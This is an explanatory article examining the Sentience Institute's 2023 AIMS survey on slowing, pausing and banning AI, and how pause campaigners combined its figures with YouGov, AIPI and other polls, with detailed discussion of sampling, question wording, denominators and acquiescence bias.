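# The Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey and its use in the debate over pausing AI

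## What the 2023 survey asked and found

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a series of opinion surveys that the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit think tank, has run among American adults since 2021. In mid-2023 the Institute added a supplement on AI safety, in which 1,099 adults answered questions about slowing, pausing and banning AI development. About 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Among those who had an opinion, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down. Campaigners for a pause have cited these numbers as evidence that the public supports one. Sceptics reply that the question wording helped produce the majorities, or that such answers carry little political weight.

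The idea of a six-month pause came from "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model OpenAI released that same month. According to an article in the magazine Humanist Perspectives, the letter received over 33,700 signatures, including those of the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

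The Sentience Institute studies how people treat beings that can feel, and its main AIMS survey is mostly about AIs that might one day be sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering. The first wave, in late 2021, had 1,232 respondents. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, report on a second wave of 1,169 people in April and May 2023, run partly to see what had changed since the release of ChatGPT. The supplement followed between May and July with another 1,099 people. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that they kept some questions from the main survey but removed the word "sentient", and shifted the emphasis from morality to risk and regulation.

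The 2023 AIMS results come from two surveys, a main survey and a supplement. They are easy to mistake for a single poll because the Sentience Institute's announcement, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, uses the word "poll" in its headline and presents both sets of results without distinguishing them. Every figure on slowdowns and pauses comes from the supplement's 1,099 respondents, including the 71% who wanted regulation to slow AI. The 63% in favour of banning smarter-than-human AI also comes from the supplement. A separate 71%, who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, comes from the main survey. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions a further wave in 2025 with a new supplement.

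### The sample and its margin of error

The researchers recruited through iSay/Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. They aimed to match the 2021 estimates of the American Community Survey, a large census study, on age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. The match was close. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people aged 55 or over made up 38.8% of the sample and 38.5% of American adults, and that people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree made up 22.5% of the sample and 20.8% of adults.

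The team used weights to correct the remaining differences between the sample and the census. They used raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the census on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until it matches on all of them. Large weights make estimates less precise because a few people then stand in for many, but this survey needed only small adjustments. The design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance of an estimate, was 1.02, and the effective sample size was 1,082.

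The survey included checks on the quality of the answers. One item began with a remark about the history of robots and then told respondents to choose "Agree" if they were reading. The questions on which AI companies and products people had heard of included decoys such as "Talos Systems", to see how many respondents would claim to know them. The researchers put the questions on risk and regulation before most of the questions on the moral standing of AIs, so that the moral questions would not influence the answers on policy. They also preregistered the survey, filing a public plan before collecting the data. The preregistration did not cover the later analysis by Bullock and colleagues, who tested their hypotheses about trust and regulation on existing data and offer the results as a baseline for other work.

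The usual formula gives the 69.1% support for a pause a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.691 × 0.309 ÷ 1,082)). If chance in who answered were the only source of error, support among all American adults would very probably be between 66% and 72%.

The formula assumes a random draw from the whole adult population, but panel members are volunteers. Quotas and weights can give a sample the right number of pensioners or graduates, but they cannot guarantee that the pensioners who join survey panels think about AI the way other pensioners do. The Institute's later work gives some idea of how much this can matter. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the main survey to 1,099 people from the Institute's usual panels and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers, using its "Representative Sample" option (*Prolific Data May Misestimate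 Some AI Attitudes*, 2026). Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66% in the usual panels and 57% on Prolific. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between samples of this size.

The people on Prolific were more educated, more liberal and far more used to AI, but those differences mostly did not account for the gap. On the study's index of caution about sentient AI, the measured traits explained only 7.6% of the difference between the two groups. The usual panels match the census better, notably on income, which is a fair reason to prefer them. Still, nine points is about three times the formal margin of error, so the supplement's percentages are somewhat less certain than that margin suggests. With an error of nine points, a reported 69% would still be a majority, and a reported 63% only just. The margin also doesn't cover any effect of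 question wording on the answers.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

Discussions of these results often conflate a slowdown, a pause and a ban. Under a slowdown, AI development continues at a lower speed. A pause halts development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. A ban prohibits it and need not have an end date. A person can sensibly want one of these policies and reject the others. For example, a company that trains its next model a year later than planned has slowed down, but it hasn't paused in the letter's sense or given anything up permanently.

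The table sorts the main results of the supplement accordingly. Its last column shows which respondents each percentage counts.

| Policy | What respondents judged | Result | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pace only) | The pace of AI development | 48.9% too fast, 30.0% fine, 18.6% not sure, 2.5% too slow | All respondents |
| Slowdown | Public campaigns to slow down AI development | 71.3% agreed | Those with an opinion |
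| Slowdown | Government regulation that slows down AI development | 71.0% agreed | Those with an opinion |
| Pause | A six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development | 69.1% supported | All respondents |
| Ban | Banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans | 62.9% agreed | Those with an opinion |
| Ban | A global ban on data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human AI | 64.4% agreed | Those with an opinion |

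The researchers copied the pause question from an April 2023 YouGov poll. They first told respondents about the pause letter, then asked about pausing "some kinds of AI development", which was less specific than the letter's proposal. The Future of Life Institute wanted to halt only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, but respondents could have taken the survey's phrase to mean chatbots, face recognition or military drones. The question also didn't specify who would impose the pause or what would happen after the six months. The 69.1% result is therefore better evidence of sympathy for some kind of pause than of support for the letter's particular terms.

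The proposed ban on smarter-than-human AI is also vague. The researchers chose not to define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because they wanted to record how people respond to the phrase itself. The term usually refers to a system that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Elsewhere in the supplement, the researchers asked how many years away the first AGI was, and 34% thought it already existed, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the Institute's summary for policymakers. These respondents may picture something close to ChatGPT, and may understand a ban quite differently from an AI researcher.

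### Who the percentages count

For the agree-or-disagree statements, Pauketat and colleagues excluded people who chose "no opinion" before calculating percentages. For the pace and pause questions, they used the whole sample. The 71% and the 69% are therefore shares of different groups, though *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* describes both in one sentence as shares of "the U.S. public".

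Leaving out respondents with no opinion can change a result considerably. The 71.0% support for regulation that slows AI is a share of those with an opinion, so converting it to a share of all respondents means multiplying it by the proportion who had one. If as many people had no opinion on regulation as were unsure about the pace of AI (18.6%), support would be 57.8% of all respondents. On the same assumption, support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI would fall from 62.9% to 51.2%, and support for a ban on large data centers from 64.4% to 52.4%. The real shares without an opinion may have been smaller or larger. Support for regulation would fall below half of all respondents only if more than about 30% had no opinion, compared with about 21% for the ban on smarter-than-human AI, so the slowdown results are considerably more robust in this respect than the ban results.

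The pause result needs no such correction, because the 69.1% support is a share of all respondents, including those who were not sure. The other 30.9% either opposed the pause or were not sure, so supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one. Leaving out the unsure, as the researchers did for the agree/disagree statements, would have raised the figure for support.

The choice of denominator also explains part of an apparent contradiction in the table. Only 48.9% of respondents said that AI development was too fast, yet 71% wanted regulation to slow it. Excluding people who were not sure raises the "too fast" share to 60.1% and shrinks the gap from 22 points to 11. Some people who thought the pace was fine, or had no settled view of it, must still have agreed with slowing it down. They may have wanted regulation as insurance, or found it easier to agree with a statement than to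 dispute it. The researchers did include a reversed version of the regulation statement and a pause question that gave the critics' case.

The percentages also don't show how strongly people felt, because they count "somewhat agree" the same as "strongly agree". Bullock and colleagues give averages on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as the midpoint. Regulation that slows AI scored 4.90 and the ban on smarter-than-human AI scored 4.66, so the typical respondent leaned mildly towards these policies. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations close to 2, and included both firm support and firm opposition.

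### Control, trust and excitement

Among respondents with an opinion, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, which fits badly with a picture of a frightened public that wants AI stopped. Only 27% of all respondents trusted the creators of an AI to control all current and future versions of it, and 23% trusted the makers of large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to put safety ahead of profits. The questions differ, and the first percentage excludes people with no opinion, but a plausible reading is that many people think powerful AI can be controlled and doubt that its developers will manage it on their own.

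The researchers asked how much people trusted six parts of the AI system: training data, algorithms, output, engineers, companies and governments. Governments came last. Bullock and colleagues report an average of 3.09 out of 7 for governments and 3.42 for companies. People who wanted government to slow AI down therefore had little trust in it. They did tend to agree that governments have the power to enforce AI regulation effectively, with an average rating of 4.79.

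From the same analysis, Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation. In the simple correlations, however, respondents who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (−0.28). This is because they also tended to trust AI companies (0.68) and AI itself (0.62), and both of those go with opposition to a slowdown. Trust in government goes with more support only when the regression compares people with similar levels of trust in companies and in AI. Even then, the effect on the single direct question about trust is small, at about 0.08 of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for perceived risk. A good part of the support for slowing AI thus seems to come from people who are wary of everyone involved, including governments.

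The researchers also asked how much respect, admiration, compassion, awe, pride and excitement people felt towards AIs, and excitement and awe ranked highest. All six emotions are positive, so the ranking cannot show whether people were more excited than afraid. Pauketat and colleagues consider this excitement together with people's moderate trust in engineers, training data, algorithms and output, and conclude that the public takes "a nuanced position of supporting slower development without stopping development altogether".

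This inference is reasonable, but it is indirect because none of the policy questions offered a complete stop to AI development as an option. People did not separate slowing from banning very sharply, since support for a slowdown and support for bans correlate at 0.64 in the analysis by Bullock and colleagues. But the majorities for the two bans are compatible with the inference, because a ban on machines smarter than humans would not affect most of what people knew as AI in 2023. A respondent could consistently support that ban, enjoy using ChatGPT and want the rest of the field to continue more slowly.

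## How pause advocates used the survey with other polls

Campaigners for a pause usually cite the AIMS results together with two other American polls from 2023. One was a very large poll that YouGov ran a few days after the pause letter came out. The other came from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded that year to commission surveys and argue for caution on AI.

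### The YouGov and AIPI polls

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause, in a question that AIMS later reused. Of these adults, 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% moderately supported one, which gives the 69% that campaigners quote. Another 13% were opposed and 18% were not sure.

AIMS used different panels one to three months after YouGov and got a nearly identical result, which is good evidence that YouGov's result was not a fluke of one sample. The match is not evidence of how people would have answered a different question.

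YouGov asked about a pause again between 7 and 11 April, randomly assigning 1,000 adult citizens to one of three wordings. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% when the question left out the letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' case. Advocates often give the range as 58% to 61%. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes two later YouGov polls from 2023, with support at 56% in June and 58% in late August. The 69% from early April is therefore the highest of YouGov's 2023 results. AIMS was conducted at about the time of the June poll, and support in it was 13 points higher.

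YouGov also surveyed 1,001 voters for AIPI between 18 and 21 July, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. AIPI published the results in two press releases in August. The first, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reports that 62% of voters were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited, and that 72% wanted to slow its development. The second, on specific policies, reports that 65% supported making developers demonstrate that advanced models are safe before release, with 11% opposed. According to AI Impacts, 49% supported a legally mandated pause on AI research and 25% opposed it.

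AIPI stated in its launch release that its mission was to channel how Americans feel about AI and "pressure lawmakers to take action". That aim is a reason to look at which results AIPI put first, though not a reason to distrust YouGov's fieldwork. The 72% for slowing down appeared in the opening lines of the first release, while the 49% for an enforced pause came later and got much less attention from campaigners.

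### The "72% to 8%" figure

According to AIPI's launch release, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. Advocates have repeated these figures together ever since, but they almost certainly come from two different questions.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) gives the wording of both questions. In one, voters read brief arguments, then chose between "We should go slowly and deliberately" (82%) and "We should speed up development" (8%). In the other, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*, a news report on the release, gives the 82% and 8% figures.

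AIPI could have misprinted 82 as 72, although the opening lines of the release also give 72% for slowing "AI development and usage", which fits the question about development and deployment. The release is also inconsistent about the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, giving 83% in the opening lines and 86% in the list of findings. The campaign group PauseAI repeats the 72% to 8% result and the 83% figure. The Sentience Institute repeats the 72% to 8% result and adds a result of 72% to 15% from a more detailed version of the question, which matches neither question in AI Impacts' summary.

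Correcting the figure weakens the advocates' case only slightly, because people who want to slow down still outnumber those who want to speed up by six to one (72% to 12%). The 82% is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it looks, because someone happy with the present pace could also choose "slowly and deliberately".

### Who cited what

The Sentience Institute was among the first to combine the polls. In its policy post, it cited the 49% of AIMS respondents who thought AI development was too fast alongside the 72% of AIPI respondents who wanted it slower, and called the result "clear evidence" of public support for slowing down. It advised people working on AI safety that they could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals". The Humanist Perspectives article also cited the 49% alongside the pause letter.

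PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt, keeps a web page of polls. As of January 2026, the page still listed four AIMS results, on slowdown campaigns, slowdown regulation, the six-month pause and the ban on smarter-than-human AI. PauseAI doesn't mention there that three of the four results exclude people with no opinion. It also lists AIPI's slowdown figure and credits it to YouGov.

A 2024 copy of PauseAI's page *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* also included a poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 50% favoured a pause and 25% opposed it. The 2026 copy omits that result but keeps another from Rethink Priorities, on the risk of extinction. PauseAI may have had an innocent reason for the change, but support for a pause looks stronger to someone who reads only the newer page.

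In September 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an indefinite pause, made one of the fullest early cases for taking the issue to the public. She relied on YouGov and AIPI polls and did not cite AIMS. She used AIPI's 82% rather than the merged figure, and also mentioned the lower Rethink Priorities result.

### The argument built on the polls

The advocates' argument has three premises: that the polls measure something people really want, that this is the policy the advocates propose, and that politicians who see the public support for it will be more likely to act.

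To defend the first premise, advocates point out that several pollsters found more support than opposition in 2023, with samples from about 1,000 to over 20,000 people, and that YouGov's results differed by no more than four points across three wordings. Sceptics mostly challenge this premise by criticising how the questions were worded.

Elmore argued that visible public support would make a pause look less politically risky to politicians and help them resist industry lobbying. The AI Policy Institute similarly argued in its launch release that the size of the majority gave politicians an incentive to support a slowdown, though it conceded that AI was less salient than other issues. The Sentience Institute cited research finding that public opinion substantially affected policymaking and Supreme Court decisions. It also warned that policies much more lenient or extreme than the public wanted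 could provoke a backlash. By that reasoning, a large majority for a mild policy could count against campaigners who want a drastic one.

### Six months, or until AI is safe?

The campaigners want much more than the 2023 questions described. Elmore called for a global, indefinite moratorium on developing the most capable models until it is safe to proceed. PauseAI (2024) proposed to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. In support, PauseAI wrote that the US public "strongly supports a pause (64% - 69%)". The upper figure matches the YouGov and AIMS results, which concerned a six-month pause on "some kinds" of development.

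A six-month pause has known drawbacks and ends by itself, whereas a halt until somebody shows that AI is safe could last for decades. PauseAI thinks such a halt would have to be global because countries and companies will not give up a competitive advantage alone. A person could easily support the short pause and oppose the long one, while someone very worried about AI might support the long one and think six months pointless. The 69% figure doesn't measure how many people hold either view.

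Elmore's answer to this kind of objection was that advocates should convey the aim of a law and leave the wording to legislatures, which will bargain over the details anyway. She also thought that demanding a pause would make milder regulation look moderate, so the demand could do some good even if it failed. These are reasonable grounds for campaigning for a pause, but they do little to justify quoting 69% as support for an open-ended one, because the two sides disagree mostly about how long a pause should last and what would end it.

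Other questions from 2023 suggest that support fell as the proposals became more binding. In AIPI's July poll, 72% of voters supported slowing down AI, and 49% of the same sample supported a legally enforced pause. In another AIPI result on PauseAI's list, 49% supported an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI and 20% opposed it. In a March 2023 poll of Americans by the British firm Public First, which AI Impacts also lists, 24% thought banning all new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

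By 2025, pollsters were asking about a pause closer to the one campaigners proposed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". This pause would end when a condition was met rather than on a set date, although passing regulations is easier than proving safety.

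The Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, commissioned the research firm Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and they rated several of these benefits and risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% then said such systems should not be developed until they are proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said "never", so about 34% took the conditional position that PauseAI and Elmore hold.

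A separate question in the survey, about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, also got 64% support. This supports the campaigners' position much better than the 2023 polls did, because the question included their condition. But 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and pharmaceutical-style regulation was about as popular. Bryson Gillette found that the pause was among the three most popular approaches only in some groups, including women, people on low incomes and people who had never used AI tools. Respondents rated each approach separately, and many must have supported both a pause and regulated development, so the survey could not show which they would choose.

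The Future of Life Institute said its survey was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey of US attitudes to developing what people call AGI or superintelligence. It cited recent polls by YouGov, Quinnipiac and Pew but did not mention AIMS, which had asked about banning smarter-than-human AGI two years earlier. AIMS is still on PauseAI's list, but it is no longer the obvious poll to cite. Newer polls describe the technology in more detail, and some found more public concern. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, compared with 49% on a similar question in AIMS.

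AIPI itself ran the most direct test of what people would choose. In June 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The "ban" in these questions was close to the campaigners' proposal. It would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. The alternative was either no regulation or "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models. The table shows the results beside those of the earlier polls.

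| Poll | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% | 13% |
| AIMS supplement, May to July 2023 | The same | 69% | 31%, including not sure |
| AI Impacts, listing AIPI's July 2023 poll | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |
| Verasight, July to August 2025 | Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% | 16% |
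| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on more powerful AI until proven safe, or no regulation | 63% | 17% chose no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% chose standards |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Even among Democrats, the group most in favor of the ban, only 26% preferred it to standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the think tank AI Policy Institute (AIPI), concludes that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". This reading is more credible because AIPI has no obvious motive to play down public caution.

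Campaigners can fairly object that the question favored standards by describing guardrails that would prevent AI "from evading human control". Many campaigners doubt that anybody knows how to build such guardrails. If they are right, voters were choosing between a harder route to safety and an easier one that may not exist. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. At least 48% of the sample must have agreed with that statement and also preferred standards to the ban (82 + 66 − 100). These voters' main disagreement with PauseAI may be about whether standards can keep AI under control, and none of the polls measured what they would want if standards could not.

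## Whether the wording produced the majority

Wording can greatly change answers about AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, were not certain why their result was so different, but noted that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. If one description can matter that much, the preface to a pause question might also account for some of the 69%.

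### One side's case

AIMS copied its pause question from YouGov. YouGov first told people that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had signed a letter asking for a pause, "citing fears of the 'profound risks to society and humanity'". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, otherwise thought highly of the poll, but objected in April 2023 that the question cited a thousand prominent supporters and no opponents, which he thought would push people towards the pause. He suggested including a statement from each side.

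The AIMS researchers also asked a version that gave only the case made by the letter's critics, who expected AI research to bring "enormous social and economic benefits". Support was 65.9%, compared with 69.1% for the original (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024), a small drop for a complete change of argument.

The drop would probably have been larger if different people had answered each version. In their report on the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues give both percentages as shares of all respondents, so the same people answered both versions. Someone who has just supported a six-month pause may not want to then oppose it. By the second question, respondents had also read both sides' arguments, whichever version came first. The 65.9% therefore does not cleanly measure how people respond to the critics alone.

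YouGov's experiment later in April avoids this problem because each person saw only one version. Support was 57% with the version without the letter, which is the most direct answer to Wildeford, only four points below the original wording. With the balanced version, which added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research, support was one point below the original. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested".

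That experiment could have missed an increase of several points in support caused by the preface. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about seven points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 333)). The preface is very unlikely to have created the majority, though, since most people supported a pause without it.

Support for a pause changed more between YouGov's two polls than between any two of its wordings. On the original wording, support fell eight points in about a week. The first poll came soon after the letter, and the second sampled adult citizens instead of all adults. In the second, the pause question also followed a series of questions about human extinction, which one might expect to raise support.

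Rethink Priorities found lower support when it polled 2,444 adults in April 2023: 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Its question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added an opposing view from other technology leaders. Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain the lower support.

The choice of panel may also explain some of the difference between the Rethink Priorities and AIMS results. Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific, and Pauketat and colleagues later found that Prolific participants saw less risk in AI than people on the panels AIMS uses. Elsey and Moss adjusted the Rethink Priorities results by estimating opinion for each demographic group and weighting the groups by their share of the population. But demographic differences explained little of the gap between Prolific and the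 AIMS panels, so this adjustment may not have removed the panel's effect.

Rethink Priorities also offered "neutral" as an answer. People without a firm view may choose mild support when a question has no neutral option, so adding one should lower support without raising opposition. Support in the Rethink Priorities poll was nine points lower than in YouGov's balanced version, but opposition was five points higher and the share taking neither side was only four points higher, so the neutral option can account for less than half of the difference in support.

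The table puts the 2023 pause questions side by side.

| Poll | What people read | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% not sure |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | The same | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | No letter and no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | The letter and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
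| Rethink Priorities, April | Technology leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% | 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
| AIMS supplement, May to July | The letter and its fears | 69.1% | 30.9%, including not sure | Counted with "oppose" |
| AIMS supplement, May to July | The critics' case | 65.9% | 34.1%, including not sure | Counted with "oppose" |
| AIPI, July, as listed by AI Impacts | "A legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 26% |

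AIPI's question got the lowest support, but it was about a legal pause. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop voluntarily, and a person can consistently want that without wanting a law. Elsey and Moss found a hint that people made this distinction. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to a federal regulator for AI, but support for a pause did not vary by party. They suggest that some people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily. AIPI's 49% is therefore a better guide to support for a legal pause, but it is not evidence that YouGov's wording misled anyone about a voluntary one.

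### Agreeing with both sides

The 71% support for regulation that slows AI comes from a question that asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, which is called acquiescence bias, so the figure may overstate support. To check for this, the AIMS team also asked about the reverse, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", and 37% agreed, according to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

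Suppose that the same people had responded to both statements. If they had all answered consistently, the two percentages could not sum to more than 100%. They sum to 108%, so at least 8% would have agreed both that they supported the regulation and that they opposed it. If exactly 8% did, 63% would have consistently supported it and 29% consistently opposed it. A simple correction is to average the two versions. In the first, 71% were in favour, and in the second, 63% did not agree that they were opposed, which gives an average of 67%.

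The overlap could be much larger than 8%, because some people may have agreed with neither statement. Each percentage point of people who agreed with neither adds a point to the overlap. If 13% agreed with neither, then 21% agreed with both, and consistent supporters fall to 50%. At the extreme, only 34% would be consistent supporters and there would be no consistent opponents. Consistent supporters outnumber consistent opponents by 34 points (71 − 37) in every case, so acquiescence could mean that fewer than half of people hold a settled view in favour of slowing AI, but not that more people hold a settled view against it. The actual overlap can be calculated from the raw answers, which Pauketat and colleagues have published.

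The calculation depends on the same people having opinions on both statements. Humanist Perspectives' *AI’s Moment is Here. Let’s Get it Right* (2023), an article by Justin Bullock, who co-wrote the supplement's report, reports 64% support for the regulation. This lower figure appears to be a share of all respondents, which would mean that about 10% had no opinion. If another 10% had no opinion on the reversed statement, the 37% becomes 33% of all respondents, and the sum is 97%. In theory, it is then possible that nobody agreed with both. But that would require most people with no opinion on one statement to agree with the other, which seems unlikely, so 8% is still a sensible minimum.

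Careless answers, by contrast, would not push the sum of the two percentages above 100%, because someone who clicks at random agrees with each statement about half the time. They would also reduce a large majority. Random clicking among the five answers to the pause question would produce 40% support, so if a tenth of the sample had answered that way, support among everyone else would have been about 72%.

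The AIMS team included three invented names, "Talos Systems", "Amari" and "singular classifier", to check whether people would claim to have heard of them. Those who did were probably careless or inclined to say yes. Excluding these people from the results of the two regulation questions would help show how much of the overlap comes from carelessness or a tendency to say yes. AI Impacts suspects that absurd answers are relatively common in surveys about AI. In three surveys from 2023, between 6% and 22% of respondents said that AI was already smarter than humans, although some may have believed it.

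Pollsters can reduce acquiescence bias by giving people two opposing positions. The think tank Data for Progress did this in 2023 with messages for and against slowing AI. According to AI Impacts, 56% agreed with the case for slowing and 35% with the case against. Support was well below 71% but still clearly ahead of opposition. The AIMS pause question is also less exposed to this bias than the regulation question, because people chose between "support" and "oppose".

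Acquiescence may also explain part of the 22-point gap between the 71% who wanted regulation to slow AI and the 48.9% who said development was too fast. The pace question offered "too fast", "fine" and "too slow", so respondents had no statement to agree with. Bullock's 64% is a share of all respondents, as the 48.9% is, and using it reduces the gap to 15 points. Averaging the two regulation statements, as above, would reduce support to about 60% of all respondents and the gap to about 11 points.

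### The surrounding questions

The other questions in a survey can affect how people answer. Most of the main AIMS survey concerned the moral standing of sentient AIs, while the supplement concentrated on risk and safety. Both included a question about a global ban on developing sentient AI. Pauketat and colleagues report that support for the ban was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in the supplement a few weeks later. That difference is too large to attribute to chance.

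The natural explanation for the difference is that a survey full of questions about danger makes people more wary. Some respondents had probably just considered whether AI would cause human extinction. The researchers reused items from the main survey partly to compare a moral framing with a risk framing, but they are cautious about what caused the difference and list as a limitation that they did not systematically vary the framing. The two surveys had different respondents, dates and questions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

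YouGov's two polls from April 2023 are some evidence against a strong effect of context. Critics had complained that YouGov asked about extinction only after telling people about the letter's "profound risks". In the second poll, YouGov moved the extinction question ahead of the pause question and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes, including nuclear weapons and asteroids. It also let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction.

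If the whole eight-point gap in AIMS came from the risk framing, and the pause question was equally sensitive to it, support for a pause would fall from 69% to about 61%. That is what YouGov found with the same wording in its second poll, though the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Vague terms and unformed opinions

Another weakness of the AIMS questions on smarter-than-human AI is that the researchers did not define "artificial general intelligence" or similar terms. Besides the 34% who thought AGI already existed, 23% thought human-level AI did and 24% thought superintelligence did, according to Humanist Perspectives. Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond human level, so fewer people should think it exists. Many respondents evidently did not clearly distinguish between these terms.

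This may raise or lower support for a ban. Someone who thinks AGI means ChatGPT may support a ban because they dislike chatbots, or oppose one because they use them. But the statement specified AI "smarter than humans", so people had something to judge even if they did not know the term AGI. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, which described superhuman AI before asking about it, also found a majority for holding it back.

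A more basic worry is that people had no real opinion until a pollster asked for one. Elsey and Moss called such answers "pseudo-opinions" and regarded their own results as preliminary for that reason. Questions about the probability of extinction seem to produce many such answers. AI Impacts notes that one survey found a median estimate of 1% for extinction from AI by 2100, while another, with different framing, found 15%.

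Opinions about a pause look firmer than that. Across the polls in the table, support ranged only from 49% to 69%, even though the polls differed in wording, panel and policy. Answers also fit people's other views in the Rethink Priorities poll, where those who worried more about AI or expected more harm from it were more likely to support a pause, and those who expected it to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. These results are hard to explain if people were mostly improvising, though they don't show that people had thought about how a pause would work.

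### The sponsors' stake

Several of the organisations behind these polls had an interest in the results. AI Impacts warns that Public First, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, as well as AIPI, may have agendas. A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

The Sentience Institute does advocacy as well as research, and around the time of the survey it published an op-ed titled "We Need an AI Rights Movement". Some of the survey's risk and safety questions drew on the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in Time magazine for governments to shut down all large computing clusters for AI. The AIMS statement about banning large data centers resembles that demand. A sceptic could fairly say that respondents were judging proposals from one side of the debate.

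However, the Institute wants rights for AIs, which gives it some reason not to want the public frightened of them. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who were more cautious about AI tended to show less moral concern for it, and they warned that attention to AI risk could disadvantage AIs that deserve protection. The Institute also took its pause question from YouGov, preregistered the survey and published the 37% figure, even though it weakens the Institute's own 71% figure.

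The pause results do not follow the sponsors' interests either. Outside AIMS, the highest figure in the table came from YouGov's own poll and the lowest from AIPI, which had the clearest motive to find support. AIPI's other questions could still be slanted. One included the option to go "slowly and deliberately", a phrase that makes the cautious answer sound like common sense.

### How far the figures fall

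Accounting for the objections to the wording lowers the estimate of support for the pause from 69% to somewhere between 50% and 60%. The plain and balanced questions point to a figure in that range, and the 49% support for a legal pause is just below it. The objections don't reverse the result, because supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable polls.

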